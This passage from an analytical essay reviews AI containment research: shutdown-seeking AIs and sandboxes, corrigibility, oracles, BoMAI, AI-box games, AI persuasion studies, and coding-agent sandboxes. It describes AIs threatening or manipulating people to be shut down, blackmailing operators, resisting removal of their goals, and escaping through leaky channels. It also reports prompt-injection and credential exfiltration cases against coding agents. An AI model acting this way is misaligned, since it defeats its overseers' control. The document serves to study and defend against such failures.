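The theorem also assumes that the AI wants to shut down and acts on that desire immediately. Conitzer credits two earlier papers with the idea. In one of them, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent observes nothing because it is dead.

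They prove that an agent of this kind treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of zero forever. Its attitude to death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. If one job gives a reward of 0.6 at each step and another gives 0.3, the agent takes the first job and avoids death, which gives zero. Subtracting 1 from both jobs' rewards makes them −0.4 and −0.7. The agent still prefers the first job to the second, but it now prefers death to either. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, theorists expect such a shift not to change behaviour.

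Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. Other tripwires need a designer to specify a condition, and a clever AI might find a way around it. An agent that wants to die needs no such condition, because it will destroy itself as soon as it is competent enough. They call the suggestion tentative, because a suicidal agent is itself a danger unless it has a safe way to destroy itself, and they leave providing one as a design problem. Their theorems also don't let a designer control how competent the agent will be when it succeeds. Conitzer's button and inner sandbox are attempts to provide both a safe way for the agent to destroy itself and control over its competence when it does.

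Another of their results applies to the button. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings never observes its own death, so every risk it survives makes it more confident that there was no risk. Suppose an off button works half the time, and such an agent has pressed it five times and is still running. The agent's odds that the button works half the time, rather than never, have fallen by a factor of 32 (2⁵). An agent that wanted to shut down would soon give up on this button and look for another way, so Conitzer has good reason to insist on a reliable one.

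Goldstein and Robinson moved the idea closer to real AI systems. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, placed in what they call an unfriendly environment, which prevents it from shutting down until it develops a dangerous ability. People can also let it shut down in exchange for work. They argue that shutdown is much easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Developers could define it as the AI's computing use falling below some threshold, and could train the AI by rewarding it heavily whenever it pressed an off button.

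Goldstein and Robinson also expect the goal of shutting down to cause less trouble than most goals once the AI has achieved it. An AI that wants a thousand paperclips may keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because it can never be quite certain that it has made them, whereas an AI that has shut down cannot check anything. The AI might still take precautions before shutting down, such as disabling people who could interfere, but they think that simply trying to shut down would be more reliable, since people might resist being disabled.

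The proposal assumes that the AI ends up with the goal its developers meant to give it. Conitzer points out that a prompt giving a language model a goal is only one of the things that shape what the model does. If earlier training has taught the model to complete every objective it receives, it may postpone the shutdown until it has done its secondary task as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes to the world. If developers instead train the goal in directly, the AI may appear to pursue it in every test but pursue something else outside them.

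Goldstein and Robinson accept much of this. They agree that an AI trained to seek shutdown might learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. They also concede that their proposal does little to protect against an AI that acts safely in tests to get released, or one whose desires later change.

A commenter on an online draft of Goldstein and Robinson's paper argued that a general-purpose model would learn to press the button only in the training world where pressing it had earned a reward. The commenter also asked what "shut down" would mean for an AI that runs as many copies, or that has just trained a slightly different version of itself. One of the authors replied that some agents keep a running memory, and that for them shutdown could mean adding nothing more to it. The commenter answered that an agent with a frozen memory could still act, for example by copying itself to other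 computers, which seems right. Shutdown may be easier to define than human flourishing, but it is clearest for a single program on a single machine, and many agents don't run that way.

### Threats and manipulation

An AI that can't reach its off switch may try to get people to press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analysed this with a simple model in *Corrigibility* (2015). The AI acts, its programmers choose whether to press a shutdown button, and the AI acts again. The AI cares about its ordinary work unless they press the button, in which case it cares about shutting down. They prove that the AI will sometimes give something up to stop the programmers from pressing the button if it values shutting down too little, or to get them to press it if it values shutting down too much.

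For example, suppose that the work is worth 10 to the AI and shutdown is worth 100, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the programmers press the button if the AI behaves well. Good behaviour is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9. Suppose also that doing something alarming halves the value of the work but raises the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent. The alarming act is then worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5, so the AI does it. If shutdown were worth 10, the same as the work, good behaviour would be worth 10 and the alarming act 9.5, so the AI would behave well.

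Soares and colleagues explore making the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Such indifference is hard to achieve. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button press, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Goldstein and Robinson agree that indifference would avoid manipulation, but think it would be considerably harder to train into an AI than a plain desire to shut down.

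They reply that manipulation reveals a badly built environment, which developers can then fix. Suppose an AI whose job is to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. The developers turn it off and design the next version to get less reward for misbehaving than for working. One way is a slow shutdown, in which they reduce the AI's computing power until it can't manipulate anyone but isn't quite off. Their online draft also describes two off buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown the AI wants and one for a "sad" shutdown it wants to avoid. People could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one.

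This is a reasonable reply when the first offence is a disturbing picture. It is much weaker when the first offence could be a disaster, because the developers might not survive to learn from it. The two buttons also require the AI to have a more complicated goal, and Goldstein and Robinson recommended shutdown as a goal partly because it was so simple.

Commenters on the draft focused on serious threats. One argued that an AI given a hard task, such as automating AI safety research, would find it far easier to fail catastrophically than to succeed, and that either would get it shut down. Another replied that any AI whose goal depends on what people do might make threats, and suggested that people commit to shutting down a shutdown-seeking AI as soon as it makes a plausible one. A third comment pointed out that if an AI demands money for a staples factory and threatens to blow up a building,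 people will try to switch it off. Since it can't make staples when it is off, it has a reason not to threaten them. An AI that demands to be switched off lacks that reason, because people's usual defence gives it what it wants.

The commitment to comply would remove the AI's reason to carry out a threat, as long as the AI believed the commitment and thought of making a threat before doing harm. But the AI would also learn that one threatening message gets it shut down, so it would never do any work. Goldstein and Robinson call such losses a "safety tax", the usefulness that people give up for safety. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, and then building AIs with other goals for public use. They admit that the public AIs would have no tripwire.

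In Conitzer's design, the designers hope for an AI that does useful work because it can't leave the inner sandbox. That AI also has the strongest temptation to make threats, because its primary goal is still out of reach and it can send messages to people who could help. In the variant where developers promise to shut the AI down after it does a reasonable job, they control the shutdown, so the AI could threaten them instead of doing the work.

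### Wasted effort, dependence and other AIs

Even if the AI threatens no one, it might spend all its time looking for a way out. Conitzer thinks this could well happen with one of today's language models, but that developers should be able to set things up so that a capable AI soon sees it is better to give up, at least for a good while, and get on with the task. Companies will have a strong incentive to build AIs that make such decisions well. Conitzer still worries that a company might reject the whole design for the small benefit of an AI that never looks for a way out.

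Whether the AI gives up searching depends on how much more it values shutdown than work. If shutdown always comes first, an hour of searching is better than an hour of work, however small the chance of success. If shutdown is worth 1,000 hours of work, for example, the AI stops searching once its chance of success falls below 1 in 1,000 per hour. But if the same AI can reach the button and has 5,000 hours of useful work ahead of it, it will do the work first unless delay makes shutdown worth much less to it. The theorem requires an AI that presses the button immediately.

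In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson describe a different way to keep the AI from seeking dangerous abilities, which is to give it the goal of shutting down if it can. They interpret this goal as either not developing the dangerous ability or shutting down. An AI that stays weak has then already achieved its goal and has no reason to search for an exit. It also has no reason to work in exchange for a shutdown, so it would need some other goal to make it useful. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that designing a reward that captures the either-or condition would be a challenge.

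If the AI escapes only after people have come to depend on it, they could go back to an older, slightly weaker AI, provided that the shutdown did not immediately do too much damage. But Conitzer points out that the AI may have escaped because something changed in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery. The older AIs might be able to use the same discovery, and the backup would then fail for the same reason as the original.

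Conitzer worries that an AI with access to the button might delay pressing it so that it can help other AIs shut down. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects, so the delay would be pointless because helping others does nothing to shut down the AI itself. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what the act is evidence of. If the AI helps others, that is evidence that similar AIs also help others, and one of them may help it. Functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if for everything that reasons the way it does, may also imply that helping is worthwhile.

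Helping other AIs could mean interfering with computers worldwide, and the designers meant the quick exit to prevent such interference. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down "without outside help from other AIs", which might remove the motive. Conitzer admits that the concern may seem fanciful and doesn't expect such behaviour from present AI. But the design is for AIs that can think at least as broadly as people, and people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated such an AI's reasoning is.

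### Stopping after a shutdown

Many other proposals aim for an AI that lets people turn it off. These work only if people recognise when they should turn it off and are willing to give up its benefits. Conitzer's design doesn't depend on either, because the AI turns itself off, but people still have to decide whether to turn it on again.

After every shutdown, developers may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox slightly. In the invented example, the AI needed a hacking score of 5 to leave and was dangerous at 8. If developers raise the exit level by one point after each shutdown, after three restarts an AI can't leave until it is already dangerous, even though no single change looked reckless. Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers compete over who is comfortable with the bigger risk. A shutdown will often have a harmless explanation, such as a puzzle that was too easy, so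 developers who want to continue will usually have an argument for it. OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026, when it restarted tests after a warning.

Goldstein and Robinson welcome restarts as a way to learn, and Conitzer accepts a careful restart. But the theorem assumes that people immediately stop creating stronger AIs. Repeated attempts to create a stronger AI violate that assumption, however careful they are, and people's safety then depends on the quality of each investigation.

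The assumption must also hold for everyone who could build a dangerous AI. If one company's AI presses the button and the company stops, a competitor with no inner sandbox can still go ahead.

### Adding the exit to other safeguards

Conitzer also considers the weaker claim that adding the shutdown goal and the sandboxes to other safeguards can help and never makes things less safe, though it may waste some computing power. Developers would make the AI's secondary goal as safe as they could, then add the exit in case they had failed. They would not have to foresee every danger, because an exit that covers only some dangerous abilities is still better than none.

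An AI that is more powerful than its developers intended might turn out to be wonderful for humanity, in which case the exit would do harm by shutting it down. Conitzer therefore assumes that people want any AI to shut down if its abilities make them uncomfortable, even if that means missing those benefits.

That assumption is easy to accept, but it doesn't seem to be enough. The sandboxes and the button may be harmless additions, but the shutdown goal may give an AI that was otherwise content to do its secondary task a reason to threaten people into shutting it down. The goal could also weaken safeguards that rely on developers being able to correct the AI's goals. Goldstein and Robinson note that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

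## Boxes that only answer questions

Conitzer's inner sandbox lets text messages through, and an AI that can write messages may talk someone into helping it. Other researchers have asked whether an AI could do useful work if its sandbox let much less through. Their standard example is the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

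Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, holds that an oracle is strictly safer than a general AI, but warns that people could still fall for its traps or manipulation, or come to depend on its answers. The comparison seems right for the same AI with and without other ways to act, since the version with more ways to act can also talk. It is less clear in practice, because people who believe an oracle is safe may trust it with more important questions.

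In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case, a simulated world of intelligent machines that leaks no information. He argued that such a world would be pointless because people could not observe it, and anything they did observe could affect them. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the problem and proposed a protocol that might at least delay the harm. It lets out only the few shuffled yes/no answers that Babcock and colleagues later classed as heavy containment.

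### What 20 bits can carry

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and each further answer doubles the number of different messages the AI can send. Twenty answers can therefore distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, allowing for how predictable the language is. At that rate, a page of perhaps 3,000 characters can distinguish about 2³⁰⁰⁰ messages, a number with 904 digits.

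Twenty bits are enough to pick one item from a list of a million or to give a number to six digits. A chemist with a million candidate molecules could ask which one to test first. An engineer could ask whether each of twenty bridges needs repair. In both cases people already know the possible answers. Twenty bits are too few to describe a molecule that isn't on the list, or to hold a computer program or the reasoning behind an answer. The chemist can test the recommended molecule, but an engineer who learns only that a bridge is sound must trust the AI or inspect the bridge anyway.

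Some long answers can stay inside the sandbox because a machine can check them and send out only the result. A proof checker could read a thousand-page proof and report whether it is valid in a single bit. People would then know that the theorem is true but not why, and the checker would have to withstand anything the AI wrote.

With repeated use, the information that gets out adds up. Twenty bits a day come to 7,300 bits a year, or more than two pages of text, so an AI that plans over months could send a long message in instalments. Shuffling makes it harder to spell out a message, because the AI doesn't know in what order people will read its answers. But people have to match each answer to its question, and once they do, all 20 bits get through. If they saw only the shuffled answers, they would learn only how many were yes. That number has 21 possible values, so it carries at most about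 4.4 bits, but the answers would be nearly useless.

The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of the harm it can do. If people ask whether a design is safe to build, a one-bit false yes may be enough to get a dangerous design built.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe one such design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one message exists that would eventually get it released. The designers give it a list of permitted answers that contains no such message. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If the estimate is too high, the list could include a dangerous message.

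Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message leads to an escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want designers to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also want the oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer, so that it has no reason to spread a message across several answers.

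Some answers are hard to judge even after the outcome is known. If designers ask which of several research projects will succeed, they can fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. Other answers come true because people act on them. If an oracle names a promising stock, investors may buy it and push up the price.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

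An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to bring about what it predicts. If it can choose its words freely, it may choose those most likely to make the prediction come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks instead want warnings that help them prevent those risks.

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle writes an answer, the system usually shuts it down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure" instead, and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event the oracle was asked to predict and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Because the oracle can earn a reward only in an erasure, it does best to write every answer as if nobody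 will read it.

Suppose the question is about a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers *o*. A suitable reward is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Write *q* for the probability of an erasure, and *m* and *v* for the mean and variance of *F* when nobody reads the answer. Then

expected reward = −*q* × [*v* + (*m* − *o*)²].

An answer that nobody reads can't change *m* or *v*, and chance alone sets *q*. The oracle therefore does best by answering *m*, its honest estimate. It gets no reward for a message that persuades people to release it, because they read the message only after the oracle has received a reward of zero.

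Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. They made published predictions partly self-confirming by having each company earn 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would earn 6 when nobody sees the prediction, the counterfactual oracle answers 6. Once people read this, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would do better to answer 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly that (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

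The counterfactual oracle thus gives up accuracy when people read and use its answers. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones. This matters little for a warning, since people want to know what will happen if nobody acts on it, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know next month's share price.

The oracle also needs questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be prepared to test it after an erasure, without having seen the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Learning is slow too. If 1 question in 100 ends in an erasure, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes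 a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people would not lose any real answers.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives by mapping which variables affect which. The state of the actual world has no effect on the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. This assumes that nobody, including the AI, can tamper with the scoring system and that the AI cares only about this reward.

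Conitzer worried that an AI working unobserved might plant a trick in its work in case somebody read it early. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from tricking an early reader unless that reader can change its reward. But if training has given the AI some other aim, it may gain from tricking a reader at any time, so Conitzer's worry still applies.

### An operator in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes letting an AI hold a real conversation with a person who is in the box with it. The AI, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero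 reward for any remaining steps.

BoMAI is "myopic" because it tries to maximise only its rewards for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until those rewards are final, so power outside the room is worthless to it. BoMAI has a reason to keep the door shut, unlike Conitzer's AI, which wants to reach its off switch. But BoMAI still has a reason to influence the operator, who gives the rewards.

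In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. This happens less often as BoMAI has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, assuming its hypotheses include a true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. That assumption requires an enormous set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer could in principle calculate, which makes BoMAI, in their words, "wildly intractable".

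Showing that BoMAI is harmless requires a further proof, because it acts on its model of the world, which may be wrong. The model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, or as whatever number the computer's memory holds. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changes the memory.

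Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is ½, needing ten more cells divides the weight by 1,024. A hypothesis in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to keep track of that world while the door is shut, which should take extra memory.

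As *β* approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless hypotheses for good provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the truth does. Evidence for this assumption comes from a public leaderboard, OpenAI Gym, where memory use rose with the size of the environment among learning programs with above-median scores. This shows that people can test the assumption, but it is weak support for a claim about every possible hypothesis. The design also requires a room that lets no information out.

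The proof puts no upper bound on how long "eventually" might take. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), repeats this argument and still describes BoMAI as impractical.

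Even a harmless BoMAI would optimise its answers to convince the operator. Correct answers earn more reward only if the operator can recognise them. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking, in the next episode, for the best argument against the previous proposal, so that operators gradually judge better. They think people can safely solve this problem by trial and error because BoMAI has no goals outside the room. That seems too relaxed when people will act on the answer. A faulty drug design that convinced the operator could injure patients even though BoMAI had no goal of hurting anyone.

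"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. The paper argues that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. This works if the operator recognises the threat, but the operator must then discard that session's answers.

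### The AI-box role plays

How much protection people need depends partly on how easily text can sway them. The best-known early evidence comes from a game in which one person plays an AI in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk only by text chat, and the AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to open the box before time runs out.

According to the page *AI Boxing (Containment)* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and Justin Corwin did so in 26. Both won many games but not all. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers volunteered and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his gatekeepers and played without a time limit. Another player, Tuxedage, reported one loss, then two wins, then two more losses, all in 2013.

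The games show that some people who have agreed to keep a box shut will open it after a conversation, but they give little indication of how often this would happen with a real AI. The gatekeepers knew that they were playing a game and that nothing dangerous would get out. They were not a random sample, and there was no comparison group. Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside the game. A human played the AI, so the results could understate how persuasive a real AI would be.

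### How well AI persuades by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four much more careful experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

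The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did, and by 8.2 points more than randomly recruited people did. Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to compete, but the AI beat this group by 5.6 points. It beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

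The result most relevant to a box comes from limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters, but it still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. The limits removed less than a third of its effect. Even those short messages carry hundreds of bits each, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI could do with 20 bits.

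Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of facts it offered. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which partners made more false claims. This fits the earlier finding that OpenAI's o3 could persuade people while failing a theory-of-mind puzzle. An operator might do better to ask for fewer claims, each with evidence, than to watch for signs of manipulation.

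The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect on donations. This fading would do little to protect a gatekeeper, because letting an AI out takes only one decision. However, giving away part of a small bonus is far easier than breaking a security rule, and these participants had no training in resisting persuasion.

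Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade people on the topic they were already discussing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied an AI that had to find its own chances to bring the topic up. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

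Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion in another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes/no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom found an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. When it did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But users with more openings were no more persuaded than the others, so a lack of openings can't be the whole explanation. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using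 it.

This is encouraging for an oracle whose operators ask only technical questions, since it would have few natural chances to argue for its release. But the comparison is imperfect, because Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and measured its average effect on many people, while an AI in a box may need to persuade only one. If, to use invented numbers, a covert attempt succeeded in 1 conversation in 10,000, a company whose staff held 1,000 conversations a day with the AI could expect a success every ten days.

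### Keeping knowledge from the AI

Optimists about boxing would control what goes into the box as well as what comes out. They argue that an AI that has never learned about people would not know how to manipulate them. Developers could train it only on abstract problems in mathematics, science and engineering. In the strictest version, they would give it only data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where another species had built the AI.

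The sandbox then has to stop the AI from learning anything else. A program can discover facts about its computer by timing its own work. The developers would therefore remove the AI's access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, so that it always gives the same result from the same data. Only rare hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray changing a stored bit, could still alter the result. The optimists say an AI can't learn anything useful from random errors. They also expect these measures to slow the AI so little that even selfish companies would adopt them.

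The argument about the sandbox is fairly persuasive, because a random error might reveal a little about how the computer stores numbers, but much less than the AI would need to know to escape. Removing clocks also makes it harder for the AI to receive signals through the covert channels Lampson described. It doesn't stop information from getting out, since someone outside can still time the AI's work.

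The argument about data is harder to accept, because most useful tasks require the knowledge that the developers want to withhold. An AI can prove abstract theorems without knowing anything about the world, but it needs a great deal of physics, chemistry and human biology to cure cancer. It has to understand voters to help win an election. To design a faster computer chip, it needs to know how present factories work and what tools they can buy, and it probably needs to talk with engineers about what they want.

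Developers may also reveal more to the AI than they intend. Even a set of abstract problems contains clues about the technology and interests of the people who wrote it. This is much harder to avoid with a language model, which learns from human writing. Developers could leave the manuals and psychology books that Babcock and colleagues called sensitive out of the training data, but ordinary stories and conversations would still show how people persuade one another.

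Partial restrictions may still be worthwhile. The AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people largely by supplying facts about British policy, and a model that knew nothing about Britain could hardly have done so. But a medical AI has to know medicine, and a long list of medical facts may persuade an operator to trust a bad recommendation.

The claim that these measures have almost no drawbacks is true only of speed. A boxed AI might prove theorems as quickly as an unrestricted one and still be unable to do most of what customers would pay for. A company that gives its AI current information about people and markets can offer far more services than one that doesn't, so competition would push developers to put that information back.

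## Sandboxes for coding agents

Programmers already pay for coding agents, whose sandboxes have far larger openings than an oracle's. A coding agent changes files and runs programs, often on the developer's own computer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice. The agent has to read and change the shop's code and run its tests, which may require installing a software package. To upload the fix to a code-hosting site, it needs the developer's credentials. The model usually runs on its maker's servers, so the agent also has to stay connected to them.

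Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents with their own sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes, from the company that makes the Docker container system, runs agents from several makers in virtual machines.

### Project files

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it limits the shell commands that Claude runs. These commands can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can read nearly every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages work outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. The file-reading tool may therefore still be able to open a file that the user has hidden from shell commands.

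Codex's local sandbox is on by default. It lets the agent change files in the project folder and temporary folders, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. The agent must ask before changing anything else.

An agent that can write only to a single project folder can still affect the rest of the computer later. The folder contains files that the developer's tools run automatically, for example when the developer builds the program or opens the project in an editor. If the agent changes one of these files, the developer may unknowingly run the changed file outside the sandbox. Docker's *Isolation layers* advises users to review an agent's changes as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

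Codex and Claude Code protect these files differently. Codex makes the whole folder that stores the project's version history read-only. Saving a new version writes to that folder, so Codex has to ask before it can record its fix. Claude Code blocks changes to a list of these files, even inside the project folder. It can still save versions because it protects only the parts of the version history folder that could make other programs run. This is more convenient, but it depends on Anthropic having listed every dangerous file.

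By default, Docker lets the agent work directly on the developer's folder, where its changes appear at once. The developer can instead choose "clone mode", in which the agent can only read the original folder and makes its changes in a private copy inside the virtual machine. The developer then fetches the changes and can inspect them before any of them run. In clone mode, the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files the developer never meant to share.

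Project files can also be dangerous to the agent's own software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings and ran a command in them before asking whether the user trusted the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

### Running programs

To test the fix, the agent runs the shop's code and code from every package the shop uses. Claude Code and Codex confine this code with features of the host's operating system, so it still runs on the host's kernel. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

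Docker lists five isolation layers: the virtual machine, network controls, a separate copy of Docker's container software, the choice of how to share the project folder, and a relay that keeps credentials outside. Each layer covers a different opening rather than enclosing the next, so the virtual machine doesn't correct a careless network rule.

Docker Sandboxes includes a separate copy of Docker because many projects need it. If the shop's tests start a database in a container, the agent can start one inside its own virtual machine. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. A user can exempt Docker commands from the sandbox, but those commands then run with the user's full access.

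The sandbox can also fail to start, for instance because a required component is missing from the computer. Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox by default. Anthropic recommends that organisations that require sandboxing use a setting that makes Claude Code quit instead.

### Packages and uploads

A coding agent may need network access to install a package that the tests require. Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed sites, and Claude Code normally asks the user when a command first tries to contact a site. A proxy, which is a relay program outside the sandbox, checks the name of each site. Codex on a developer's computer has no network access by default and must ask for it.

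In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script first goes online and installs the packages the developer has listed, and the agent then works offline. This works if the developer knows in advance which packages the tests need. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, it can't download it.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how developers can give the agent internet access while it works. They can start from an empty allowlist, allow every site, or use OpenAI's ready-made list of about 70 domains that are common sources for software. GitHub also limits its Copilot agent's internet access with a firewall by default. Developers can instead send all package requests through an internal package server, although one such server at OpenAI became a route out of the sandbox in 2026.

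An allowlist controls which sites the agent contacts, but not what it does there or whose account receives the data. A site that stores files for the developer usually stores files for other people too, possibly including an attacker. If the agent can upload to that site, data can leave the sandbox over a connection the allowlist permits.

An outside report showed Anthropic that an agent can leak files through a site on its allowlist. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can't function without contacting Anthropic's own service, so the allowlist included that service. A malicious file in the user's folder led the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter had worked as designed. Anthropic's engineers now describe an allowed site as a "capability grant", because allowing the site allows everything the agent could do there.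 They added a relay that accepts only requests belonging to the user's own session.

OpenAI's ready-made list has the same weakness, since it includes GitHub and GitLab, which are designed partly to receive uploads. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting the agent to the types of web request meant for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads, including the upload of the agent's own fix. It can't stop every leak, because the agent's choice of which page to request carries some information, much like the bill in Lampson's example.

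For that last step, Anthropic's web version of Claude Code uses a narrower opening. Anthropic says its GitHub relay checks that the agent is uploading only to the branch, or line of development, that the user chose. The agent can deliver the fix without being free to upload the shop's code anywhere on GitHub.

Limits like these matter most when the agent doesn't detect anything wrong with its task. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and the network would have stopped this, because the request came from the user and gave the model no reason to be suspicious.

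### Credentials the agent can use but not read

The simplest way to stop an agent from leaking a password is to never give it one. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password needed only to download packages during setup, but not for one the agent needs to upload its fix.

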